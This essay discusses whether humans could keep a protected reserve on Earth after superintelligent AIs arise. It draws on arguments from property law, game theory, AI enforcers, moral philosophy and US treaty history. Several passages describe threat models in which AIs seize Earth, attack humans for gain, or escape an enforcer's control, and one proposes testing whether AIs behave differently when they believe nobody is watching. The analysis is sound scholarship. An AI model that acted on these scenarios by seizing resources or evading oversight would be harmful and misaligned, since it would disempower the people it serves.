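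Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans survive because superintelligences care about them slightly. He argues that mature superintelligences would have no use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. Looking after humans well would take very few resources. He compares the situation to discovering a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not allow to die out if saving it took little effort and was completely safe. But humans would receive only a sliver of the available resources and would never control the rest.

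The future Nesov describes might not include a reserve on Earth, because an AI could care enough to preserve humanity in some form and still take the planet. In reply to a reader, he suggested that the option needing the fewest resources could be to scan everyone's brain and bring people back later, as software or in rebuilt bodies, so that AIs could start turning Earth into industry immediately. A superintelligence that set aside even less for humans could let everyone die and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

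### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test some of this on existing AI systems. Christiano's view would gain support if systems regularly gave up a small reward to spare someone who could neither repay nor punish them, even when they believed nobody was watching, and if later generations kept doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if that behaviour faded as developers trained systems on harder tasks, or if systems left it out of the successors they designed.

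Bad results would be more informative than good ones. A system that won't give up a penny for a weaker party is unlikely to give up sunlight, but a generous system may be generous only because it has never had the chance to take anything big. Yudkowsky makes this point about people with little ambition, whose behaviour doesn't show what they would do with the universe because nobody has ever offered it to them.

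Some stronger powers in history could take what they wanted. They consisted of humans, who usually had at least some concern for weaker people, so their record can show how valuable land had to become before that concern stopped restraining them.

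## The view that property rights and institutions could protect a reserve

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could live among far more capable machines as retirees live among workers today. Retirees do little paid work, many own a good deal, and the rest of the population could easily overpower them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", Hanson gives two reasons why workers don't kill retirees and take their property. Workers have social ties to retirees, and killing and robbing them would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone relies on. Hanson concedes that workers expect to retire, whereas ems would not expect to become human. But ems would retire too, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

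If the second reason is strong enough, a human reserve could survive even if its neighbours didn't care about its residents. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson advises people to worry less about robots' values than about whether robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

Hanson does not promise that this would last. In MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes ems crowding into a few dense cities and leaving the rest of Earth to humans "at least for a while". The whole em era might last only a year or two. A typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so a law that had protected humans for about three months would seem as old to ems as the US Constitution seems to Americans.

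### Why robbing humans might worry other owners

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace describes how law could protect a minority. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms. Law ends this when a very large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to win over most of that group, measured by power, before somebody reports the plot. People who learn of the plot take a risk even by not reporting it, and every new recruit makes a leak more likely.

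If the plotters succeed anyway, they belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob minorities, and some of them could be robbed next. Grace sees nothing specifically human in either deterrent, so she expects both to work on machines without empathy. Humans could be very weak and still be safe, as long as there were many strong parties and no small group of them held most of the power.

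Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies this reasoning to Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in everyone's property. He expects the same fear to protect humans even if their labour became worthless and they lived entirely on income from their property.

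Suppose digital minds own the rest of the Sun's output in equal shares. Seizing Earth's portion too would make each of them richer by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the seizure also raised each one's chance of later losing everything by more than that, or about one in two billion, the expected loss would exceed the gain. So a machine with no concern for humans might leave them the sunlight out of caution. Early on, though, when Earth was most of what there was to own, the gain would be much larger and a slight risk would not outweigh it.

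### Trade and the promise not to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein rely on trade instead. They begin with the present law, under which AIs are property and their owners may delete them. In their model, humans and AIs each get 3,000 points if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

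A peace treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue. A promise to leave a human reserve alone has the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce contracts, such as one to swap a vaccine for computing time. If each swap gives each side 3 points, 1,667 swaps are worth more than a successful surprise attack.

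The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how patient the parties are. If each swap is worth δ times the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one swap a day, a party that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would still prefer to attack. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting generally just means that more swaps are needed, but above that rate no number would be enough. Even patient parties might attack if each feared that the other was about to.

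Trade also protects only people who have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if AIs are short of energy, since they would then gain more by seizing humans' share than by trading. It also fails against an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war. To keep war damaging for AIs, they suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, hurting AIs far more than humans. A reserve would have trouble maintaining such a system, since the chip factories would be outside its borders and perhaps off the planet.

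In AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says his argument differs from Salib and Goldstein's mainly because in theirs, AIs still want to employ humans. His argument suits a reserve better, because the reserve's residents might have no work to offer. But it depends heavily on digital minds seeing the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

### The line around a reserve

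Grace warns that an obvious dividing line in society makes a minority easier to rob. Everyone can guess which side the others will take, so the plotters hardly need to recruit. And if no other group is so clearly separate, the robbery looks like a special case, and other groups don't fear being robbed next. She thinks it would be terrible for humans and robots to have different laws, or to live under separate legal systems as foreign nations do. A human reserve draws such a line when it lets one kind of being settle and keeps another out.

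Assadi reaches a similar conclusion from history. He thinks AIs would be most likely to expropriate humans if a powerful and sharply separate AI society suddenly encountered them. His clearest case is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the 19th century and removed most of the survivors. The two peoples shared no legal system, so the colonists could take the land without making their own property titles less secure.

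His evidence that expropriation ruins an economy comes from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. But the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, and expropriating one distinct group might do much less damage.

Portugal's Inquisition is a closer comparison. It confiscated the assets of merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who explains that foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they could not recover money they had lent to imprisoned merchants. The harm spread to other owners, as Grace and Assadi would expect, but the Inquisition continued. It kept the proceeds and used them to find more victims, while the whole country suffered from the lost trade.

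Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to a war of extermination. If many kinds of AI developed inside mixed organisations, they would have little reason to unite against humans, and legal rights would give them even less. He doubts that AIs' superior coordination would change this. Even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to commit to future actions, and a company as well coordinated as Amazon does not rob ice cream sellers on the beach. None of this would restrain a single AI that overtook everyone else, but in January 2026 Assadi put the chance of rapid software self-improvement, which might produce such an AI, at 5–10%.

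If he and Grace are right, a reserve would be safer if it shared its neighbours' courts. Its residents could own shares in digital companies and borrow from digital lenders, who would lose money if anyone seized the land. Assadi would also let AIs own land, which would give them a greater stake in the shared legal system. But the reserve would serve its purpose less well as AIs came to own more of it.

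Common property law also protects owners better than it keeps a territory intact. A government can force a sale at the market price, or tax land based on what the highest bidder would pay, without making other owners fear theft. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets for the far future partly because trade moves resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first. Voluntary sales could therefore break up a reserve. A ban on selling to outsiders would prevent that, but it would also exempt the land from ordinary property law and mark humans out as a separate group.

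### A digital majority built to support the reserve

Shulman and Bostrom suggest another option, which is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to uphold the arrangement that protects humans, and design their successors to want the same. The first designers would have to know how to make a machine care about the arrangement, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. But they would not have to succeed every time, because the majority could police any minds that did not want to uphold it.

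The difficulty is keeping a majority that supports the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds very often, so generations could be short. Suppose everyone supports the reserve at first, and each generation permanently loses 0.1% of the remaining support. Supporters become a minority after 693 generations, which takes 58 years if there is a new generation every month. Exact copying could make the losses far smaller, but designers have to change something to make a better mind.

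Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib object that this assumes a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and that no such institution has ever existed. A majority might therefore be easiest to preserve under a dominant institution, which could protect or abolish the reserve regardless of what the majority wanted.

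If every digital mind had a vote, opponents could also rewrite the property rules by buying the most computing power and creating the most voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves could have to share their voting power with the copies. Goldstein and Salib consider capping AIs' combined share of the vote, limiting their reproduction or requiring new AIs to hold basic liberal values. They would entrench many of these rules in a constitution. Entrenchment has a mixed record in real autonomous regions, and here it would have to restrain a population that might control nearly all the weapons and industry, a power that capping its votes would not reduce.

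### An enforcer on every spacecraft

Forethought proposes leaving enforcement to a superintelligent AI that no colony could overpower. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that protects people and enforces contracts but does nothing else. Forethought's nightwatchman would have a similarly short list of duties. It would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves as they liked.

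Every probe leaving the Solar System would have to carry a nightwatchman. On arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony, which might require monitoring every large factory and every new superintelligence. It would also block any further probe that didn't carry a copy of it. Forethought writes about whole galaxies and does not discuss human reserves, but a ban on taking Earth would fit easily with the property rights that nightwatchmen enforce.

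Forethought asks for "100% reliability", because a single colony might be able to destroy everything. If each of *N* star systems has an independent chance *p* of escaping control, the chance that none does is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

With 4 billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, *N* is 4 × 10²⁰. For a 99% chance of no escape, *p* would have to be about 2.5 × 10⁻²³. Forethought thinks that backups, error correction and formally verified software may one day make perfect reliability possible. Protecting Earth from seizure would be easier, since a distant rebellion would matter only if the rebels could reach Earth and defeat its defences.

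The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but identical nightwatchmen could all have the same bug. Forethought would consider using very different designs, but acknowledges that each additional design raises the chance that at least one is flawed.

The rule about probes has a more basic gap for a reserve on Earth, because the most dangerous neighbours would already be in the Solar System and would not need to leave it. Forethought also wants an unchallengeable enforcer in every inhabited star system, which would include this one, but humans would have to install it before nearby digital minds became strong enough to refuse.

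### Who restrains the enforcer

A machine nightwatchman that could stop a digital civilization from taking Earth could also take Earth itself. Human guarantors have usually had rivals who might object, but the nightwatchman would be designed to have none. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, but it expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified powers.

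Even a perfectly obedient nightwatchman would stop protecting Earth if the people or machines able to change its orders told it to. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for instance after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Whoever could add a rule could presumably also delete the one protecting Earth, and most of the voters might be digital. Making that rule permanent would prevent its deletion, but future humans could not change it either, even if they wanted to share the planet.

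Forethought also suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. The distance would stop a disaster in one galaxy from spreading to another, but it would not protect Earth from its neighbours in the Milky Way, so Earth's nightwatchman would have to stay on.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a liberal democracy would agree to any permanent concentration of power, because democracies exist partly to prevent it, though they do not discuss nightwatchmen. Several rival powers could share the job of protecting Earth instead. Hanson expects something like this balance anyway. In *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he predicts a lawful capitalism in which the best AIs in each field have many similarly able competitors. Each competitor would have reason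 to stop the others from seizing the planet, at least until they found a way to divide it among themselves.

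## Moral objections to a human reserve

Humans might be wrong to want a reserve even if rival powers or a nightwatchman could keep it safe forever. Its land and energy could support other minds, perhaps far happier ones, and the residents would need a better reason for excluding them than having lived there first.

### The lives a reserve would prevent

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Olle Häggström imagines Nick Bostrom doing the final programming of a superintelligence and choosing whether to reserve the Milky Way for humans and their descendants. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive there if he reserved it, but giving it up might allow for 10⁴⁵ beings, all of them happier. With these numbers, which are only illustrative, the reserve would prevent a billion trillion possible lives for each life it contains. Häggström thinks that if morality is about maximising happiness, reserving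 the galaxy would be far worse than every immoral act ever committed on Earth.

Bostrom pointed out that a galaxy is a tiny fraction of the universe. Häggström compares this to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he would also prefer to keep the galaxy, and might even fall for the excuse himself, but he objects that nobody who did so could claim to give morality great weight.

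In Häggström's example, one person has complete control, so the rest of the universe makes no difference to the choice. It would make a difference in a negotiation. Suppose that someone who cares only about total happiness can either accept a deal that reserves one galaxy in a hundred billion or fight for all of them. Fighting is better only if the chance of losing everything is below one in a hundred billion. Shulman and Bostrom recommend compromise partly for this kind of reason. But once digital minds were powerful enough to break the deal without risk, they would be in the position Häggström describes, and they would need a moral reason other than maximising happiness to keep their word.

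Whether a reserve also makes sense as a hedge between moral views depends on how people handle their uncertainty. One method is to multiply the probability that each view is right by the amount at stake if it is. By this method and with Häggström's numbers, anyone who saw a one in 10²¹ chance that total happiness is all that matters would have to give up the galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that people should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if those people think it would probably be better not to. Giving every view a share of the resources is one way to get that result, because the view with the most at stake would then not determine how all of them are used.

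Humans may also have special duties to people who already exist. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, the duty to make people happy does not include a duty to create happy people, so nobody wrongs a digital mind by never creating it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans even have a reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own, because they would then owe those beings the resources. Most people reject the strict person-affecting view, which also implies that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. A milder version gives existing people some extra weight.

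Neither version does much to justify a reserve as large and lasting as Bostrom's. Nearly all the humans who would live in the Milky Way over billions of years are as hypothetical as the digital minds who could live there instead. Once digital minds exist, they also count as existing people.

Many people deny that anyone has to hand over property to whoever would benefit most. They see giving away your own things as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong. This is probably the most natural defence of a reserve, but it works only if Earth belongs to humans.

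### Equal status and separate territory

Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with racial supremacy applies to human privileges in general, and a territory that admits only one kind of mind is an obvious example. They test such privileges against two principles that Bostrom published with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2014. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that work the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. The second principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

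An accurate emulation of a human would have the same moral status as a human if it had the same conscious experience. Equal moral status wouldn't settle whether it may live in the reserve. Norway can require a visa from a Kenyan, who has the same moral status as a Norwegian. But the reserve would need a reason to exclude the emulation other than its hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans in a similar situation. They imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably limit this, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents put up enough money to support each child. Similar limits on digital minds that can copy themselves would then be acceptable. By this standard, a reserve could ban copying inside its borders and perhaps limit how fast its residents think.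 It would be much harder to defend turning away an emulation that agreed to all these limits.

Other arguments for special treatment are also incomplete. Humans may owe different things to very different minds, and some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. But emulations are not very different from humans, and some other digital minds might have greater needs or a higher moral status than humans. States routinely favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, so defenders of the reserve could describe it as a community looking after its members. However, a digital administrator who had worked there for years might belong to that community more than a human stranger from a distant country. Theories that base each side's share on its bargaining power would favour humans only while humans were strong, and could later justify taking the reserve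 from them.

Giving humans money may be harder to justify than giving them territory. If every mind received an equal income, growth in the number of digital minds could push the payments below what a human needs to survive. Paying humans more could mean keeping one human alive for another day with money that would have supported a digital mind for a year.

Digital minds' support for a human reserve would not necessarily remove the objection, because designers could have built them to want it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to give them particular attitudes. They see two differences with machines. A machine has no natural default preferences, so programmers have to give it some, and they might be able to do so without leaving it in conflict with itself. These are decent reasons to think it is acceptable for designers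 to build in respect for humans. But designers could produce equally sincere support for almost any arrangement, including one like apartheid South Africa's, which presented exclusion as a homeland for each people.

### Who counts as a biological human

A reserve also needs a line between humans and machines. People already have pacemakers, artificial hearts and powered limbs, and Hans Moravec has speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain while preserving the person. If voters adopted his rule of banishing anyone who outgrew human limits, they would have to decide which replacements exceeded those limits.

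A hypothetical woman, Ines, lives on Earth with her ten-year-old son and has a disease that kills brain cells. The only treatment replaces them with artificial cells that work at the same speed. After a few years her whole brain is artificial, but her memory, intelligence and character are unchanged. Moravec would banish people for "robotic conversion" as well as for "major growth", so Ines would have to leave, even though he was worried about dangerously powerful people and she is no more powerful than before her illness. Because her brain changed gradually, it is also unclear when she would have to leave.

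Moravec's payment to exiles might not keep Ines safe. He expects that anyone in space who fails to keep up with the neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and that this may be routine for people who leave Earth too late. Ines doesn't want to keep redesigning herself, so exile could kill her. Moravec also suggests that voters might let one copy of a person stay behind, but a copy of her original brain would have the disease, and a copy with an artificial brain would break the same rule. Her son would have to lose his mother or follow her to a place that wasn't built for human bodies.

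A fairer rule would limit residents' abilities, whatever their brains are made of. Ines could stay if inspectors regularly checked that nobody had upgraded her artificial cells. She would lose some privacy, and her neighbours would have to trust the inspectors. But an emulation in a human-sized robot body could pass the same inspection. The territory would then be a reserve for minds of roughly human ability rather than for biological humans.

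Children born in the reserve might have the opposite problem, because they never agreed to live there. They should presumably be free to leave as adults, but that freedom would mean little if nowhere outside had breathable air or affordable food. If the only practical way out was to become an emulation, anyone who regarded that as dying would be unable to leave. A fair arrangement would probably include funding for some human habitats elsewhere, accurate information for children about life outside, and a right to return for people who had not become dangerous. Older residents might resist all of this, because the reserve would not last if most of its young people left.

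### Waldron's waterholes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known argument that a good claim to land can expire. His *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which concerns land that settlers took from indigenous peoples, argues that a situation that began unjustly can become just if circumstances change. His *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004) illustrates this claim, the supersession thesis, with groups of people living on a dry plain.

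Each group has its own waterhole, and there are enough for everyone, so group G may tell group F to keep away from G's water. One year, every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G now has to share, even though its original claim was valid.

In a second version, F greedily forces its way to G's waterhole before the drought, while refusing to share its own. That is unjust, but once the drought comes F may stay, because G would have had to let it in anyway. In a third version, F could have reached another waterhole in the west if it had never invaded, but the journey there from G's waterhole would now kill many of F's small children. G still has to share, because the children did nothing wrong.

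Waldron's main real-world example is New Zealand, where his own ancestors settled. The British acquired more than half of the country's land from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750. Waldron accepts that this history was unjust, but points out that the population is now about twenty times larger than in 1840 and that most people, including most Māori, live in cities. He supports apologies and perhaps symbolic compensation, but rejects simply returning control of the land to its former owners.

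In *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, Waldron (2003) distinguishes two reasons for respecting earlier occupants. The principle of first occupancy gives a special right to whoever takes possession of empty land. Philosophers since John Locke have usually added that the first occupant must leave "enough and as good" for others, and most accept that an occupant who once met this condition can later fail it. The principle of prior occupancy is that newcomers should not disrupt a settled community, however it got there.

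Waldron was writing about human peoples, but his argument is easy to apply to a human claim to Earth. Humans were here before any digital mind. However, first occupancy protects only peaceful possession, and much of their land has changed hands by force. Prior occupancy is a better defence against newcomers, but it would also protect digital minds that had been on Earth for a few generations, so it would count against removing them to make a reserve.

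If humans have a good claim to their reserve and digital minds have plenty of energy elsewhere, humans may keep them out, as G may keep F away from its water in Waldron's example. If digital minds later ran so short of energy that many would stop running for good, humans might have to share. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human would sustain 120 digital minds, so the energy for eight billion people could save nearly a trillion digital minds. Even so, in Waldron's drought G must ration its water but need not die of thirst so that a larger group can drink. Humans might likewise have to give up spare land and sunlight, but they could keep what they needed to live.

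Digital minds might also cause the shortage by copying themselves too many times. Like the children in Waldron's third version, the copies would be innocent, so they would still have a claim. A neighbour could therefore create a claim to Earth by making more minds in need.

Critics have similarly complained that the original thesis seems to reward wrongdoers who hold out long enough. Waldron answers that people should still stop an injustice while it is happening and reverse it while they can. If they fail and circumstances change, he thinks they may not deny anyone justice merely to deter future wrongdoers, just as they may not hang an innocent man to deter criminals. A reserve would therefore depend on early limits on copying outside its borders, where its residents might have no say.

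### Replies to Waldron

Some critics doubt that the conditions for supersession are often met in practice. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether the colonisation of Australia qualifies. Waldron agrees that nothing guarantees supersession. To claim supersession, a digital civilization would have to need Earth, not just be able to use it more efficiently. That need would be hard to show while the civilization had nearly all of the Sun's output to live on.

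Douglas Sanderson objects that Waldron treats the wrongs against Indigenous people as finished. According to the abstract in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), Sanderson accepts that circumstances have changed but argues that the injustices are continuing. If digital minds took Earth and then kept humans out of their courts for a century, the humans would have a grievance about the exclusion as well as the original taking.

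Another question is who decides which changes matter. Christie, in *The Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's own remark that everything depends on which circumstances people treat as morally significant. Christie worries that settlers' ideas of justice end up replacing Indigenous ones. Digital minds might similarly count unused computing power as an urgent problem and give no weight to a human's attachment to a particular valley.

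Other philosophers accept that the land may stay with its new occupants but deny that the occupants then owe nothing. In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) distinguishes restitution, the return of the thing itself, from reparation, which can include payment and a sincere admission of wrongdoing. F may be entitled to stay because it needs the water, but it can still owe G something for the years before the drought.

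Harrison bases this debt on the harm the victims suffered, but that basis becomes difficult to apply after several generations. The victims' descendants might never have been born if history had gone differently, so it is hard to say that the injustice left them worse off. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, bases the debt on the wrong itself. He borrows the example of a man who sneaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. The man has wronged the owner, even if the owner never finds out.

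Waldron says that G has to share with F at least until F can practicably move elsewhere. Digital minds that crowded onto Earth during a shortage might therefore have to leave once there was room for them around another star.

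## How the United States took back land it had guaranteed by treaty

The United States mostly took land from Indigenous nations whose claims were still valid, unlike the claims in Waldron's argument, which lapse because other people come to need the land. It made about 370 treaties with these nations between 1778 and 1871, and many of these treaties reserved a territory permanently. They are a useful test of whether a written promise is kept once the land becomes valuable, because their wording was often clear and the government kept detailed records of what it did next.

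### Nations with a guardian

In the 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and federal treaties that recognised their land in Georgia and neighbouring states. Georgia wanted the land for cotton, and then prospectors found gold on it. The state passed laws to abolish the Cherokee government, and the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to block the laws.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee had a right to their land until they gave it up voluntarily. But the Court refused to decide the case because it held that the Cherokee were not a foreign nation and so could not bring it. Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. An earlier ruling had stopped them from selling land to anyone except the government. The United States was therefore both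 the tribes' protector and the only lawful buyer of their land, and any dispute with it would go to its own courts.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a second case, *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. The same law let the governor raise a guard "for the protection of the mines". Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

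Marshall's ruling was a complete victory for the Cherokee and was not overturned, but it did them almost no good. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until 1833. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee to move west, did not restrain the state and had no wish to use the army against it. In 1835 federal negotiators signed a removal treaty with a small faction, over the objections of the elected Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. Soldiers forced about 16,000 people to leave for what is now Oklahoma, mostly in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died.

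### The Black Hills

The Sioux got better terms than most because they had just fought the army to a stalemate. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 ended a war over settlers' incursions and created the Great Sioux Reservation, which covered about half of present-day South Dakota and included the Black Hills, forested mountains that the Sioux hold sacred. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The treaty promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the reservation, and the United States agreed never to let unauthorised people cross or settle it. The historian Doane Robinson thought in 1904 that this was the only time the country had gone to war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded.

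The treaty also provided that no later treaty giving up any of the reservation would be valid unless at least three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an army expedition into the Black Hills, and newspaper correspondents with him sent back reports of gold, which drew prospectors. That September General Philip Sheridan ordered the army to keep them out by force, but he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. Local newspapers printed his instructions, so a prospector could reasonably conclude that the ban was temporary.

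The government tried to buy the hills in 1875. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million, while the commissioners offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant decided that the army should stop resisting the miners. Sheridan relayed the decision in a November letter, with instructions to carry it out "quietly" and keep it confidential. Many more settlers then came to the hills.

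In December 1875 officials ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation to return by 31 January or be treated as hostile. The treaty allowed them to hunt there, and the winter was too severe for them to travel. The army then attacked. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but over the following months the army took weapons and horses from those who surrendered, who then had to live on government rations.

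Congress then used food to get the land. The treaty had promised rations for only four years, and Congress had continued them voluntarily after 1872. In August 1876 it refused to pay for any more unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A new commission arrived with an agreement already written and showed it only to chiefs and other leading men. Ten per cent of the adult men signed. Congress made the agreement law in February 1877, taking more than 7 million acres from the reservation less than nine years after the treaty.

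The signature rule helped the Sioux a little when officials chose to follow it, by delaying the loss of land and raising the price. In 1888 the government asked the Sioux to give up about 9 million more acres and failed to get enough signatures. It returned in 1889 with a higher offer and, after much pressure, got them. In 1877 officials had ignored the rule, and the Sioux had no court where they could challenge the decision.

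### A hundred and three years to a judgment

Before 1946, a tribe could sue the United States over a treaty only if Congress passed a special law allowing it. Congress passed one for the Sioux in 1920, and they filed a claim in 1923, which the Court of Claims dismissed in 1942. They tried again before the new Indian Claims Commission in 1950 and lost, partly because their own lawyer had prepared the case badly. The commission reopened the claim and ruled for them in 1974. A year later, the Court of Claims said a more "ripe and rank" case of dishonourable dealing would probably never be found in American history, but held that the 1942 dismissal barred the Sioux from receiving interest. The courts could reconsider the question of interest only after Congress passed another law in 1978.

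The Supreme Court upheld the Sioux claim in 1980. Its test was whether Congress had made a good-faith effort in 1877 to pay the full value of the land. The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million on rations over the following 75 years. The Court replied that nobody in Congress had considered the rations a fair price for the land, and that their purpose was to keep the Sioux alive after the government had ended their way of life.

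The award was the land's estimated value in 1877, $17.1 million, plus 5% simple interest a year. In millions of dollars, that comes to

$$17.1 \times (1 + 0.05 \times 103) \approx 105$$

If the interest had compounded, as it does in a savings account, the total would have been about $2.6 billion. By paying simple interest a century after taking the land, the government in effect borrowed at a very low rate. One Black Hills mine, the Homestake, produced about 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002.

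The Sioux tribes refused the money because they want the land and regard taking payment as agreeing to a sale. The Interior Department invested the award for them, and nobody outside the government and the tribes knows the exact balance. PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) gave the figure in its title. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* calls the balance confidential and reports speculation in 2025 that it exceeded $1 billion. Weaver's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts it above $2 billion, which is plausible because $1.3 billion growing at 3% a year from 2011 would have reached $2 billion by 2026.

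The refusal has been hard on people who could use the money. Unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation was above 80% when PBS reported from there, and some tribal members have sued for a share because they think the land will never be returned. Tribal governments still refuse the money. When CNN asked for the fund's balance, Oglala Sioux leaders objected that publishing it would help people press for payouts.

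The Sioux may now have a better chance of recovering part of the land than they once did. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land, mostly in the Black Hills. According to the editor's note to *A Complete Text of the Bradley Bill* (2020), the bill failed because Sioux factions could not unite behind it. Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale* reports that by June 2026 all nine federally recognised tribes in South Dakota had backed work on a new bill. It could return about 1.2 million acres, roughly a sixth of what the 1877 act took, and would not affect private land. So far the tribes have only an agreement, signed in March, to share the care of 13,000 acres of wilderness with the US Forest Service (Bull, 2026).

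### Allotment

Most tribes lost land through the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, which let the government break up reservations that tribes held in common. The act divided tribal land into plots of 40 to 160 acres for individual members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds*. Many reformers believed that private property would turn Native people into prosperous farmers. Settlers and railway companies supported the act because they wanted the land.

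Once every member had a plot, officials called the rest of the reservation "surplus", and the government could buy it and open it to settlers. A tribe that had lost most of its members to war and disease received fewer plots, so more of its land counted as surplus.

Tribes also lost land through the plots assigned to individual members. The government held each plot in trust, usually for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. After that the owner got full title, and the land became taxable. Some owners sold because they needed cash, while others lost their plots over unpaid taxes. Individual ownership gave members a stronger claim against their neighbours, but it also made the territory much easier to break up, because a buyer needed to persuade only one owner at a time, whereas the Fort Laramie treaty had required three-quarters of the men to agree.

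Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped allotment. Little of it has come back, and the Bureau of Trust Funds Administration's *2026 Budget Justification* (2025) lists about 56 million acres in trust today. Selling the land did not always abolish the reservation around it, as the Supreme Court confirmed for part of Oklahoma in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020).

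### Congress without consent

The Kiowa and Comanche signed a treaty at Medicine Lodge in 1867 with the same three-quarters rule as the Sioux treaty. The Apache living with them shared the reservation. In 1892 federal commissioners persuaded 456 men to sign an agreement to allot the land and sell the surplus. The local Indian agent, who was promised land in the agreement, certified that the three tribes had 562 adult men, so the 456 signers were more than the required three-quarters.

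A payment roll from early 1893 listed many more men, 725 over eighteen and 639 at least twenty-one. The agreement was therefore 87 or 23 signatures short, depending on which age counted as adult. The signers also complained that interpreters had told them the surplus land would sell for $2.50 an acre. The agreement paid $2 million for an estimated 2.15 million acres, or about 93 cents an acre.

The interior secretary told the Senate about the shortfall in 1899, and a council of 571 men protested later that year. Congress went ahead in 1900 without asking the tribes to approve its changes, which removed the gift to the agent and added 480,000 acres of shared grazing land. It put the new terms into a bill whose title mentioned only the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho.

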